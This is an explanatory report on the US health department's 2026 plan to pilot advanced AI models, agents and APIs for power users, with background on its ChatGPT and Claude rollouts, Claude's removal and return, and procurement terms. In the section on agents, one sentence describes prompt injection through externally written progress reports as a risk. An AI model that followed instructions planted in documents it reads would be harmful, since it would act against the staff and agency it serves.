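# The US health department's 2026 pilot of advanced AI for its employees

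## The department, the tools and how the government buys them

In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out a plan for the HHS AI Power User Advanced Models and Features Pilot, which would give experienced employees unlimited access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and tools for several months at a fixed price. HHS published a draft on June 8 for companies to comment on, then invited proposals later that month, with a deadline of July 2. According to Washington Technology's *HHS to pit AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots* (2026), each pilot would cover up to 1,000 employees, with an option to grow to 10,000, and HHS intended to run pilots with several vendors at the same time. All HHS staff already had a general chatbot. The department wanted to learn how its "power users", employees who rely on a technology's advanced functions, would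 work with stronger tools, and how much security, privacy and record-keeping work would be needed before everyone could have them. Government Executive's *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots* quotes HHS officials as seeking "operational evidence that cannot be obtained from paper market research alone". The two notices describe only a plan and are not evidence that any employee has used the tools under it.

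### The department

HHS is the federal department for public health, health insurance, medical research and social services. It lists thirteen divisions outside the secretary's own offices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether medicines are safe and effective and oversees much of the food supply. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) run the public insurance programs for older people, people with disabilities and people on low incomes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) carry out and fund medical research, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) track outbreaks and other health threats. Smaller divisions include the Indian Health Service, which provides care to American Indians and Alaska Natives, and the Administration for Children and Families. Healthcare Dive puts the department's annual budget at $2.6 trillion, of which roughly $1 trillion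 goes out as contracts and other financial assistance in almost 90,000 transactions.

The most careful count of HHS staff is in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. Excluding contractors, HHS had 74,795 civilian employees in pay status on January 10, 2026, down from 93,035 in December 2024, before the Trump administration and its Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) cut the federal workforce. HHS gave a similar number, 74,210, in a staffing plan based on January levels. The FDA had 16,901 employees at the start of the year and the CDC had 10,054, according to personnel data that the Partnership to End Addiction cites.

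These are January figures, and the total may have risen since. Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told senators in April that the department was hiring 12,000 people, according to Government Executive's *RFK* (2026). The CDC, however, hired only 95 new employees between January and July, according to a union analysis in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). Based on the January total, one pilot of 1,000 users would reach about 1.3 percent of the staff, and the full option of 10,000 would reach about 13 percent.

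Two central offices are directly involved in buying AI. The Office of the Chief Information Officer runs the department's technology and includes its chief AI officer. The Assistant Secretary for Financial Resources oversees purchasing, and a unit under that official, the Office of Mission Acquisition Solutions, posted the June notice. A department-wide purchase departs from HHS's usual practice. HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* acknowledges that the divisions have long governed themselves separately, which led them to duplicate resources and share too little.

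Much of the material HHS employees work with is confidential, for reasons that vary by division. CMS staff handle insurance claims, which record people's illnesses and treatments. Clinicians at the NIH and the Indian Health Service keep patients' medical records. In its plan for a lapse in funding, HHS expected to keep 2,388 people at work on direct medical services, the vast majority of them at the NIH's hospital, the Clinical Center. Grants staff across the department read applications and progress reports that can contain unpublished research ideas, salaries and detailed budgets. FDA reviewers see drug companies' manufacturing methods and unpublished trial results, both of which would be valuable to competitors.

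In its AI strategy, HHS favors open-source tools and open standards, except where privacy, national security, trade secrets or confidential commercial information require a more closed approach. Yet the deputy secretary singles out drug approvals at the FDA, claims decisions at CMS and grant review as uses of AI in the same document. Staff handle the most sensitive files in these tasks, so an AI tool that never touches such files would be of limited use, even though it would be easy to approve.

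### What lies beyond a chatbot

A basic chatbot takes a typed question, perhaps with a document attached, and returns text. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of writing to continue whatever text it receives, one token at a time. A token may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark, and a thousand words of ordinary English come to roughly 1,300 tokens. Tokens matter to a buyer because a model can take in only a limited number at once and vendors commonly charge by the token.

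HHS also wanted premium reasoning models, long-context workflows, agentic capabilities, tools for coding and data analysis, connections through programming interfaces, and administrative controls, according to Washington Technology. Vendors sell many of these together, but the features work differently and raise different problems for a department that has to approve them.

A **reasoning model** produces intermediate working before it answers. It may break a problem into steps, try an approach, find an error and start again, though the user often sees only a summary. This working tends to help most with questions that take several steps, such as whether a grantee's spending follows a rule that has three exceptions. It also takes more time and tokens, which is one reason vendors tend to reserve their strongest reasoning models for more expensive plans.

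**Long context** is a model's ability to work with a large amount of material at once. The context consists of the model's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents provided. Early chatbots could hold a few thousand words. Several leading models now accept a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Even within its limit, a model may miss a detail when the context is very full.

**Coding and data analysis** tools let a language model write a short program, which the vendor's software runs in a closed-off environment, and use the result. This helps with arithmetic, because a model that adds up a long column of figures by predicting the next token can get the sum wrong. Staff who cannot program can also ask for a chart or a statistical test in plain English, though they may not be able to tell whether the program did what they meant.

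An **application programming interface** (API) lets one piece of software send requests to another. Unlike a chatbot, which needs a person to type requests, an API would let the department's own grants system send each new report to a model and store the reply. This is how AI becomes part of everyday processes, but it also means confidential data can leave a government system automatically, so security staff have to examine the connection as well as the model.

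An **agent** combines these parts to pursue a goal the user gives it. The model picks an action, such as opening a file, searching a database or running code. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the context. The model then picks the next action, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. HHS uses "agentic capability" to mean this ability to plan and carry out a multi-step task with software tools. **Administrative controls** are the settings the department uses to decide who may use each feature, which data an agent may access and what records of its actions are kept.

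An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose a grants analyst must compare 200 progress reports with their budgets to find projects whose spending does not fit the work they describe. Each report and its budget together contain about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. The whole set is about 2.4 million tokens, which is too much for a million-token context.

With a chatbot, the analyst uploads one report and one budget, asks whether they match, reads the answer and copies the main points into a spreadsheet, then repeats this for the other 199 pairs. At six minutes a pair, this takes twenty hours, and if the wording of the question drifts, later answers may not be comparable with earlier ones. Uploading several pairs at a time saves effort, but the model may attribute one project's costs to another. The chatbot speeds up the reading, but the analyst still has to fetch the documents,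 copy the answers and keep track of the work.

With an agent that can reach the files and the grants database, the analyst writes the instruction once. The agent lists the reports in the folder, takes the award number from each, and looks up the approved budget and the spending to date. It runs a small program to compare the amounts, then checks them against the text of the reports. One report describes two newly hired nurses, but the grantee has spent nothing on salaries. Another project has used 90 percent of its travel money in the first quarter. The agent enters each case in a table with the page number, notes the four files it could not open, and stops. The analyst now spends the time checking the cases in the table, then a sample of the reports the agent did not flag, because an agent can miss real problems as well as report false ones.

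More can also go wrong with an agent. If it misreads the format of the award numbers, it may repeat the error across all 200 files before anyone looks. If its account can change database records as well as read them, a mistake can damage the official file. People outside the government write the progress reports, and one of them could include a sentence that the model treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. These risks don't rule agents out, and read-only access would remove one of them with little downside. But they explain why HHS officials, in the draft that Government Executive quotes, listed guardrails and administrative controls among the things they needed to observe in practice.

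### From a first notice to a standing agreement

Before a large purchase, a federal agency usually asks companies questions. In a **request for information** (RFI), it tells them what it is thinking of buying and asks for advice, and often for rough prices. An RFI does not commit the government to anything. HHS's *Request for Information* for the pilot stated that it was for information and planning only, asked for non-binding prices, and said HHS would not pay companies for replying. The answers help an agency decide how to buy, including whether to reserve the competition for small businesses, and show whether a suitable contract already exists. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates contracts that other departments can order from, and HHS asked companies which of these they held.

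If the agency goes ahead, it issues a **solicitation**, a formal invitation to submit proposals by a set date. The solicitation contains the terms of the future contract and usually the criteria for choosing a winner. Many solicitations list the tasks in detail. HHS instead used a **statement of objectives**, which states what the government wants to achieve and lets bidders propose the method. This choice is understandable for AI, because a precise specification may be out of date before the contract starts. But it makes bids harder to compare, since two companies may offer quite different things for the same objectives.

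At the **award**, a contracting officer, an official with legal authority to commit the government, signs a contract that binds the chosen company to deliver and the government to pay. Contracts often include options, which let the agency buy more on terms already agreed. The possible growth from 1,000 users to 10,000 is one such option. Under federal law, agencies are generally expected to hold a competition. A **sole-source award**, made without competition, normally requires a written justification, for example that no other company can meet the need.

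An agency that wants to keep using a tool after a pilot contract ends needs a longer-term agreement. One option is a **blanket purchase agreement** (BPA), which sets terms in advance with one or more vendors. The agency usually commits no money until an office places an order, and if several vendors hold agreements, they can compete for each order. Another option is an **enterprise license agreement** (ELA), a single license for a whole organization. It can lower the price per person and spare each division its own negotiation, but the department pays for everyone, including those who seldom use the tool, and may find it hard to leave a supplier on which all its staff depend. Washington Technology reported that HHS was considering both options for the larger purchase after the pilot.

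HHS also had to choose how to pay. Many AI vendors charge software developers per million tokens used. If the invented grants analyst's agent works through each report in five steps, with the same 12,000 tokens in its context each time, the job consumes 12 million tokens. At an invented price of $5 per million, it costs $60, which is trivial for one analyst. But if 1,000 employees each run such a job once a month for six months, the bill is $360,000, and if they run one every working day, it is about $7.8 million. An agency that does not yet know how its staff will use agents cannot tell which of these amounts to budget for.

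Under a **firm-fixed-price contract**, the price stays the same whatever the vendor's costs. In the pilot, it would also stay the same however much the staff used the tools, because HHS asked for "all-you-can-eat-style access bundles", as quoted by Government Executive. The department would know its bill in advance, and employees would have no reason to limit their use while trying the tools. The vendor would bear the risk of heavy use, and could either ask for a higher price at the start or accept a loss in the hope of winning the larger contract. The price a vendor offers for 1,000 people on those terms is therefore a poor guide to what it would charge for 75,000.

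## Chatbots for all staff, and the removal of Claude: 2025 to May 2026

HHS staff had been using general AI tools for nine months when the department asked companies about a pilot in June 2026. They received OpenAI's ChatGPT in September 2025 and Anthropic's Claude in December. They lost access to Claude around the end of February 2026 because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and regained it about five weeks later, after a federal judge intervened.

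### Two chatbots at a dollar each

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called on agencies to give frontier models, the most capable on the market, to all employees whose work could benefit from them. In August, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency through OneGov, the General Services Administration's (GSA) program of government-wide software deals. Anthropic made a similar offer on August 12. GSA announced that any agency in the executive, legislative or judicial branch could have Claude for up to a year for $1, along with technical help and new models as Anthropic released them. GSA also said that one version, Claude for Government, supported work at the High level of FedRAMP, the federal program that assesses the security of cloud services, so employees could use it for sensitive unclassified material.

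The $1 price covered a whole agency, however many people used the tool. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reports that the companies hoped low prices would lead to wide uptake. The price left HHS no reason to wait. It also meant nobody had to weigh the cost of a license against the time it saved, so the department learned little about what the tools were worth to it. The offers were temporary, and HHS would face ordinary prices when they ended in autumn 2026.

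HHS started with ChatGPT. On Tuesday, September 9, 2025, Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill sent all employees an email titled "AI Deployment", telling them they could use it immediately. 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT* quotes the email most fully. O'Neill presented the tool mainly as relief from administrative work, complaining that emails and meetings distract even motivated people, and recommended it for summarizing long documents. He told staff to log in with their government email address, ask a question and follow up as their thinking developed. He also told them to be skeptical, watch for bias, treat the answers as suggestions, and consider original sources and counterarguments before making a significant decision.

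Claude followed on a Wednesday in early December. Alder's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* describes another email in which O'Neill invited staff to use either chatbot or to "ask both and compare the responses". This is a reasonable way to catch some mistakes, because if two models disagree about what a regulation requires, at least one is wrong and the employee knows to check the regulation. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models that learned from much the same text can make the same error. The advice could also have given HHS a rough comparison of the two vendors at almost no cost, though Alder doesn't mention any way of recording which tool did better.

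### What staff could enter

In September, O'Neill told staff they could put most internal data into ChatGPT, including routine, non-sensitive personal information and sensitive information about purchases. They could not enter classified information, export-controlled data, sensitive personal information such as Social Security and bank account numbers, or confidential commercial information covered by the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without authorization.

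*HHS turns on ChatGPT across the department, citing admin burden* (Buntz, 2025) also lists protected health information, such as a patient's medical record, as prohibited data, though the passages that 404 Media quotes do not mention it by name. 404 Media also noted that O'Neill did not explain which personal information counted as non-sensitive. Employees could probably have entered a spreadsheet of grantees' names, job titles and office telephone numbers, but they would have had to guess or ask whether they could include salaries.

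These limits excluded much of the work that the department's leaders most wanted to speed up. Staff could ask ChatGPT to explain a statistical method or summarize a proposed rule, but FDA reviewers could not upload a drug company's manufacturing data, and CMS analysts could not upload insurance claims containing patients' details. The FDA had its own tool for some of this work, an assistant called Elsa. According to Buntz, the agency had launched it that summer in a secure government cloud, and reviewers used it to summarize reports of side effects and compare drug labels.

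O'Neill described the rules for Claude in less restrictive terms. Staff could use it "with minimal restrictions on the types of information entered" and still comply with federal security and privacy standards. No public account of the rollout gives a list of barred data like the one for ChatGPT. Perhaps HHS had approved Claude for material that it had not approved for ChatGPT, which would fit GSA's statement about FedRAMP High. Or O'Neill may have been summarizing much the same rules more generously. The rules for ChatGPT may also have changed, because the September email said only that it was "currently" not approved for the prohibited data.

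The uncertainty made the advice to ask both chatbots harder to follow safely. For example, an FDA employee who gave both tools the same confidential study report would have broken the rules for ChatGPT if the September list still applied, even if HHS allowed it for Claude.

### The strategy of December 2025

HHS published its AI strategy on December 4, 2025, though the document bears an issue date of September 30. In its announcement, HHS (2025) called the strategy a first step, focused mainly on the department's internal operations, and set out five "pillars":

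- governance and risk management, to maintain public trust;
- infrastructure and platforms that meet users' needs;
- workforce development and a lighter administrative burden;
- health research that others can reproduce;
- modernized care and public health services.

HHS called the overall approach "OneHHS". It invited its divisions, which had long run their own affairs, to build one AI infrastructure together. The central proposal was a "OneHHS AI-integrated Commons", a shared stock of computing power, data, models and test environments. For example, a CDC team that wanted to try AI on outbreak reports could use a model and a test environment that the department already ran, where before it might have had to buy its own.

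HHS promised that its divisions would remain free to buy or build tools that suited their missions, but it reserved the option to settle on the best products and drop weaker ones. That leaves open who decides when a division prefers a tool that the department wants to retire. A new AI Governance Board, made up of senior leaders from the divisions, could settle such disputes. HHS expected the board to meet at least twice a year and to confer more often as needed.

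HHS promised employees secure, approved AI assistants for daily work, along with training suited to their roles, from clinicians to grants managers. It planned help desks and libraries of ready-made prompts, and wanted a "try-first" culture. It also planned to connect the assistants to its own systems and data, so that staff could do more than upload one document at a time. HHS listed possible measures of success, including the percentage of time saved in each role and the number of active users, but set no target for either.

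Two passages in the strategy, written at least six months before the June notice, anticipate the pilot. In the first, HHS wrote that giving power users more scope would reveal new uses, which they could then teach to colleagues. In the second, it promised to write contracts that avoid vendor lock-in, meaning dependence on one supplier because switching has become too costly or disruptive. It would do this by buying open and portable products, and by splitting large purchases into phases so that teams could adapt as the technology changed.

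The strategy stated the department's intentions, but some divisions were already adopting AI on their own. FedManager's *HHS Launches Sweeping AI Strategy as FDA Rolls Out Agentic AI Tools* reported that the FDA announced agentic tools for all its employees at about the same time.

### The cut-off

In early 2026 the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude. The company refused, citing concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

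HHS reacted within the hour. Deputy Chief AI Officer Arman Sharma emailed AI leaders across the department that it would disable Claude, according to The Hill's *'Nobody really knows'* (2026). FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported that Sharma also assured them that HHS would preserve users' history. GSA removed Anthropic from its main catalog of contracts the same day, and a senior GSA official said the company's OneGov deal was over.

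On Monday, March 2, the Office of the Chief Information Officer emailed employees that "as of today" they could no longer log in to Claude, and told them to move their work to another approved tool, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. The Hill reported that HHS removed Claude within hours of Trump's order on Friday, so the exact time of the cut-off is unclear. An HHS spokesperson told Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available. O'Neill had counted only two department-wide tools in December, so Gemini had probably been added since then, though these reports don't give a date.

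HHS moved faster than it had to. Trump had written that agencies must "immediately cease" using the technology, but had allowed a six-month phase-out for those that already relied on it. Nearly three weeks later, according to The Hill, several agencies had received no formal instructions beyond the president's social media post, and some were still reviewing their use of Claude.

HHS's AI office seems to have been unsure how far the order went. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reported that, in another message that Monday, the office said it had "temporarily disabled" access and was waiting for federal guidance. It asked the divisions' chief information officers to identify which of their systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace it, but not to change anything yet. Systems that divisions had built on Claude could therefore keep running for the time being,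 although the chatbot was shut off at once.

### What staff said they lost

The best evidence about the effect on staff comes from two anonymous sources. One, an HHS leader, told The Hill that thousands of employees had been using Anthropic's products and had only a few hours to save their work. "People lost their chats," the leader said, as well as code for unfinished projects. The leader accepted that equivalent tools existed, but said the department had wasted public money by allowing no time to wind down.

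The other, an FDA employee, told NOTUS that Claude was by far the most useful of the agency's AI tools for reviewing studies, writing regulatory documents and programming in the statistical language R. FDA staff had spent a year teaching reviewers how to write prompts, and the employee feared that the decision would "wipe out 18 months of efforts" if HHS confirmed it. Claude had been available across the department for less than three months, so the employee must have been counting earlier work at the FDA. The employee could still reach Claude through Elsa on the first day, so some of that work may still have been usable then.

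For many employees, the loss of chats that the HHS leader described seems to have been temporary. Sharma had said that HHS would keep users' history, and when staff regained access in April, HHS told them that their earlier conversations and data were back too, according to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'* (2026). Five weeks without a half-finished analysis could still have set an employee back, particularly one who rebuilt it in another tool. Neither account gives the amount of time lost, and HHS published no figures from which to calculate it.

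Other departments had a different experience. The Treasury told FedScoop that about 100 of its engineers had used Anthropic's products for coding and had switched to OpenAI and Google tools without difficulty. At the State Department, thousands of staff used StateChat, an internal chatbot that could use several companies' models. A source with direct knowledge of it said the order had shown that this design was right. NASA had one chatbot that used Claude and was planning another, and FedScoop could not establish whether either had a backup model.

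These cases suggest that the damage depended more on how users worked than on how many there were. A programmer whose code is in a separate repository can switch assistants in an afternoon, but switching takes more work for an employee who has to move drafts, instructions and code that exist only in one vendor's chat window.

### A new model inside Elsa

The FDA handled Elsa more gradually. Fierce Biotech, citing the health news site Stat, reported that the agency had originally developed the assistant on Claude. By March 2 Elsa offered both Claude and Gemini, and the FDA had told staff in a banner on an internal website that Gemini would become the primary model. The agency encouraged them to start trying Gemini before the change.

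The FDA could replace the model while keeping the screen, logins and security arrangements because the assistant's parts are separable. Staff enter questions and documents on a screen. Software behind it adds standing instructions, sends the request to a language model and displays the reply.

Elsa may give different results with Gemini than with Claude, even though its screen stays the same. A prompt that one model follows well may lead another to skip a table or summarize too briefly, so reviewers may have to test and rewrite prompts they have used for months. The FDA employee who spoke to NOTUS doubted that Gemini could match Claude at analyzing complex study reports. That was one person's prediction on the day of the announcement, and the FDA has not published a comparison of the two models in Elsa.

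It is also unclear how the change ended. The reports of Claude's return in April do not mention Elsa. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026), published in October, reported only that the FDA had begun moving Elsa to Gemini earlier in the year.

### How Claude came back

Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the defendant agencies from enforcing Trump's directive or any action they had taken in response to it. Lin called the government's conduct "classic First Amendment retaliation", meaning that officials had punished the company for what it said.

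Lin suspended the order for seven days. It took effect on April 2, and the government appealed the same day, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The government did not ask the appeals court to keep the order on hold during the appeal, TechRadar reported, so agencies had to comply. GSA (2026) announced that it was restoring Anthropic to the position it held before February 27, including its place in the contract catalog.

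No source gives the day HHS staff regained access. *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026) reported on April 6 that federal workers were receiving notices that they could use Claude again. TechRadar, drawing on reporting by the same news service, named HHS as one of the agencies. HHS staff therefore regained access by April 6, most likely after the injunction took effect on April 2. In October, HHS wrote of an "existing Claude deployment", which confirms that the department was using Claude by then.

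HHS probably restored Claude because of the injunction, although no published HHS statement gives that reason. Lin's order applies to "Defendant Agencies", a term she defined in a separate opinion, so the order itself does not name HHS. The government later told the court that agencies other than the Defense Department had informed their staff of the injunction, according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026).

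Lin wrote that under the injunction agencies could still take any lawful action available to them before Trump's order, and that the Defense Department was free to change suppliers. By the same reasoning, HHS could have dropped Claude over its price or performance, as long as it was not doing so to carry out the ban.

When the department published its first notice about the pilot in June, Claude's position at HHS depended on a temporary order that was under appeal. That position became more secure on August 27, when Lin ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. However, the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, which covers federal purchasing broadly. The company's challenge to that designation was still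 before an appeals court in September, according to Alder (2026), in *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*.

### Did the episode lead HHS to seek several vendors?

Two months after Claude's return, HHS set out to run pilots with several vendors at once. The timing makes it plausible that losing Claude influenced this plan. HHS had just lost one of its main AI tools over a weekend because of a political dispute in another department. It had asked its divisions to identify what depended on Anthropic and what the alternatives were, and the answers would have given any official who read them good reason to want more than one supplier.

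But HHS had reasons to use several vendors before any of this happened. It already had two chatbots in December 2025, when O'Neill encouraged staff to compare them, and its strategy included the promise to avoid lock-in. Parallel pilots are also a natural way to find out which company's tools work best, regardless of political risk. The loss of Claude is not among the reasons for the pilot that Government Executive quotes from the June draft.

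Any link between the cut-off and the choice of several vendors is therefore an inference. The cut-off may well have strengthened a preference that HHS already had, but the evidence does not show that it created one. In October, HHS planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition, on the grounds that only Claude could meet its needs. That plan makes it harder to argue that the department had organized its purchases so that it could replace any one supplier.

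Having several vendors would not have prevented the trouble in March. HHS staff could still use ChatGPT and Gemini on the day they lost Claude, but their chats and code were in Claude. A week's notice and an easy way to export files would have spared many of them that disruption. Those steps would not have resolved the FDA employee's complaint, which was about the quality of the replacement.

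## The request for information of June 8, 2026

At 2:29 p.m. on Monday, June 8, 2026, HHS posted notice 7571TE26Q00036_RFI, its request for information about the planned pilot. It attached a draft statement of objectives and gave companies until 4:00 p.m. on Wednesday to comment. The Office of Mission Acquisition Solutions was a natural choice to handle a department-wide AI contract, because HHS has been moving its divisions into the office's shared service for buying common information technology.

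The notice is short, and most of the detail is in the draft. Nextgov/FCW's *HHS issues call for AI to support its ‘power users’* quotes the draft directly. HigherGov and Govly, two commercial sites that list federal contracts, publish automated summaries of it. The summaries are less reliable because software can misread a document, but they include some terms that the news coverage omits.

### What HHS proposed to buy

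HHS proposed access for up to 1,000 "portable" power users, with an option to expand to 10,000, depending on what the vendor could offer. Govly's *HHS Pilot for Advanced AI Model Access and Features for Power Users* (2026) lists a six-month pilot with two options to extend by three months each. HigherGov also lists a six-month base period and a twelve-month maximum. A pilot that started on August 1, 2026 would end on January 31, 2027, or on July 31, 2027 if HHS used both options.

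Even if six months gave HHS all the information it needed, it would still have to study the results, hold a competition and sign a larger contract. Without an extension, the pilot's users could lose their tools in the meantime, as Claude's users did in March.

According to Nextgov/FCW, HHS wanted a fixed price for "all-you-can-eat-style" access, partly to learn how much AI its power users normally consume. A monthly cap would have made that harder to measure, because staff who expect to run out tend to save their allowance for important jobs, and those who reach the limit stop. Usage records would therefore understate demand.

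Unlimited access costs a vendor much more if it includes APIs, because a script can keep sending requests long after a person would stop. Another automated listing, *AI-Powered Advanced User Access Bundle Provision* (2026), describes a bundle of models, tools, APIs and analytics. If one employee's script sent a 12,000-token report to a model every ten seconds during an eight-hour day, it would use about 35 million tokens a day. At $5 per million tokens, that is $173 a day, or about $22,000 over six months. Thirty such scripts would cost more than $600,000, so bidders had good reason to ask for a fair-use limit or a higher price.

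Govly also lists optional "consumption pools" for baseline, non-premium AI but does not explain them. They may have been a way to buy a set amount of cheaper AI for routine work, such as shortening emails, instead of using expensive reasoning models for it.

The notice does not state a budget. HigherGov's software-generated estimate of the value is $250,000 to $3 million. For 1,000 users over six months, that is about $42 to $500 per person per month, too wide a range to be much use to a bidder.

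### What "portable" probably means

None of the public accounts of the draft defines "portable user." Most likely, HHS wanted to be able to move a license from one employee to another. Software vendors often assign each license to a named person, and some limit how often a customer can reassign it. "Portable" could also mean that employees keep their access when they move from, say, the CDC to the FDA, or that they can use the software on any approved device.

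The ability to reassign licenses matters in a six-month trial because some participants change jobs, go on leave or lose interest. Turnover was a particular risk at HHS, which had laid off more staff in May and begun reclassifying jobs to make some of them easier to terminate, Nextgov/FCW reported. If 200 of the 1,000 users left, reassigning their licenses would let another 200 employees take part, for a total of 1,200. Otherwise, HHS would keep paying for 1,000 licenses while learning from only the 800 remaining users.

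Reassigning licenses could also distort the results. If HHS takes licenses from people who hardly use them and gives them to colleagues who have asked for one, average use per license goes up, even if no individual uses AI more than before. HHS might then overestimate how much the rest of the department would need. It could avoid this by tracking use by person and keeping the records of those who gave up. Their reasons might be especially useful, since a wider rollout would include many people like them.

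Portability may also affect the price. A vendor that sells flat-rate subscriptions can expect some customers to use them very little, which lowers its average cost. If HHS keeps moving idle licenses to keen users, the vendor loses that saving.

### What HHS wanted to find out

The draft covered premium reasoning, long context and agentic-capable models, among other capabilities. HHS said it needed to observe power users at work to learn:

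- how they use advanced capabilities, and how these fit the department's work;
- which guardrails and administrative controls are necessary;
- which features it could switch on immediately;
- which features need configuration or integration with other systems;
- which features need further security, privacy, records, accessibility or authorization work before wider use.

HHS would have to treat these features differently. Adding a stronger reasoning model to a chatbot the department already allows might require only a change of settings, if the existing approval covers the new model. An agent that reads the grants database would need a connection to it and an account with limited rights. If the agent could also change records or send emails, officials would need to decide who must approve its actions and which logs to keep.

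A feature's readiness can also depend on the data. An employee could, with little preparation, use a long-context model to compare public regulations, but using it on a million tokens of insurance claims would raise privacy questions. A list that only marked each feature as ready or not ready would be of limited use, because HHS would need to know which tasks and data each feature was ready for.

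The plan is to learn this by observation, but if a feature needs further approval before staff can use it with confidential files, HHS cannot watch them use it that way until someone grants the approval. Staff could try the feature on public or made-up documents, but these may lack the complications of real ones, such as a patient's history across several hospitals. The pilot could therefore give good evidence about the features HHS was able to switch on early, but HHS would have to rely more on tests and the vendor's analysis for the rest.

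### The advice HHS asked for

HHS asked companies to comment on four matters, including how to expand from a pilot to the whole department without losing security, oversight or commercial parity (access to new models as soon as commercial customers get them). A vendor can train 1,000 users in small groups, and an administrator can manage their permissions largely by hand, but both would need a different system for the whole staff of 75,000.

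HHS also wanted advice on the structure of the contract, including its draft "line items", or separately priced entries. One might cover the first 1,000 users for six months, another a three-month extension, and another the additional users. How HHS divided these would affect its later choices. For example, if the only expansion line covered all 9,000 additional users, HHS could not use it to add just 500 people at the CDC. Unclear lines would also make bids hard to compare, since one company might include training in the price per user while another charged for it separately. HHS said the advice might also inform its later BPA and ELA.

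The third request was for anything in the draft that might "unintentionally limit innovation, competition, commercial parity, deployment flexibility, enterprise scalability, or Government value". HHS had reason to ask about competition. A small reseller that pays a model maker by the token could lose money on every heavy user because its own income would stay fixed, while a company that develops and runs its own models can absorb some heavy use. The option for 10,000 users could make the reseller's loss much larger. Resellers might also struggle to promise new models on release day, because they depend on another company for them.

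HHS could have reduced these problems by capping API use, or by paying a fixed fee plus a charge for very heavy use. But either change would make it harder to get the predictable bill or the view of unlimited demand that it wanted from the pilot. Companies' answers on this point also needed careful reading, because large vendors had little reason to object to terms that favored them, and a small firm that decided it could not compete might not reply at all.

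Finally, HHS invited companies to propose a different approach if it would be faster or more effective, secure or economical. A company might have suggested, for example, one platform with models from several makers instead of a separate product from each.

### Contracts, prices and unanswered questions

The notice also lists eight routine requests, from a company profile to the special terms a vendor might want. HHS asked which governmentwide contracts it could use to buy the services, a question that follows from federal purchasing rules. *FAR Overhaul*, the model text for a rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation, requires an agency to first consider whether a commercial product on an existing governmentwide contract meets its needs, and only then look at other sources.

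HHS gave two examples of such contracts, GSA's Multiple Award Schedule and CIO-SP3, and the second was about to close. *IMPORTANT*, a notice to contractors from NITAAC, the NIH center that manages CIO-SP3, gives the contract's end date as October 29, 2026. Limits on the length of new orders took effect on June 8, the same day HHS posted its request, according to OrangeSlices AI's *HHS Formalizes Timeline for NITAAC CIO-SP3 GWAC Sunset*. HHS may have reused the example from an older notice. The GSA contract was the more practical choice for a pilot that might last a year.

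Vendors could offer a price list, an informal quote or a rough estimate. But HHS told them to leave out sensitive and proprietary information, because the government could use what they sent for any purpose it considered necessary and legally appropriate. Vendors' discounts are usually confidential, so the prices HHS received were probably close to public list prices.

HHS asked companies what information they would need from the government to respond accurately to a later solicitation. Companies could also send questions, but HHS did not expect to answer them and would not take telephone calls. A vendor trying to price unlimited use would have wanted to know how many of the 1,000 employees were likely to run agents or scripts. It could tell HHS so, but it would probably have to wait for the solicitation to find out.

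### No purchase and no commitment

HHS bought nothing through the notice, which referred to the final solicitation with the words "if issued". Under *15.201 Exchanges with industry before receipt of proposals* (2026), part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, responses to an RFI are not offers, and an agency cannot accept one to form a binding contract. HHS would therefore have had to buy the 1,000 licenses separately, whatever price a vendor proposed in its response.

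*AI-Powered Advanced User Access Bundle Provision*, an entry on a contract-listing site, could be mistaken for a second deal because it describes a "firm-fixed-price subcontract" for 1,000 HHS power users. It has the same buying office, posting date, deadline and postal code as the RFI, and no contract number or documents of its own, so software almost certainly generated it from the RFI. It is not evidence that HHS made a purchase.

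### Two days to reply

Companies had 49 and a half hours to respond, about 17 of them within ordinary working hours. The same buying center had allowed eight days, from February 25 to March 5, for responses to an earlier notice listed in GovContractFinder's *AI Pilot Tool* (2026). HHS allowed two months, from December 23, 2025, to February 23, 2026, for comments on AI in clinical care, according to the Federal Register (2025). That consultation was open to the wider public and concerned health policy, so the same period would have been excessive for a software purchase. The eight-day notice is a closer comparison, though HHS used it to announce a coming solicitation, which may call for a different kind of reply.

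A large AI company with a federal sales team could have written a useful response in two days. It would already have a company profile and a price list, and it could ask a lawyer, a product manager and a pricing analyst to read the draft on Tuesday. Setting a careful price for unlimited use by 10,000 people would still have been difficult, since nobody knew how heavily they would use the tools, but HHS was willing to accept a rough figure.

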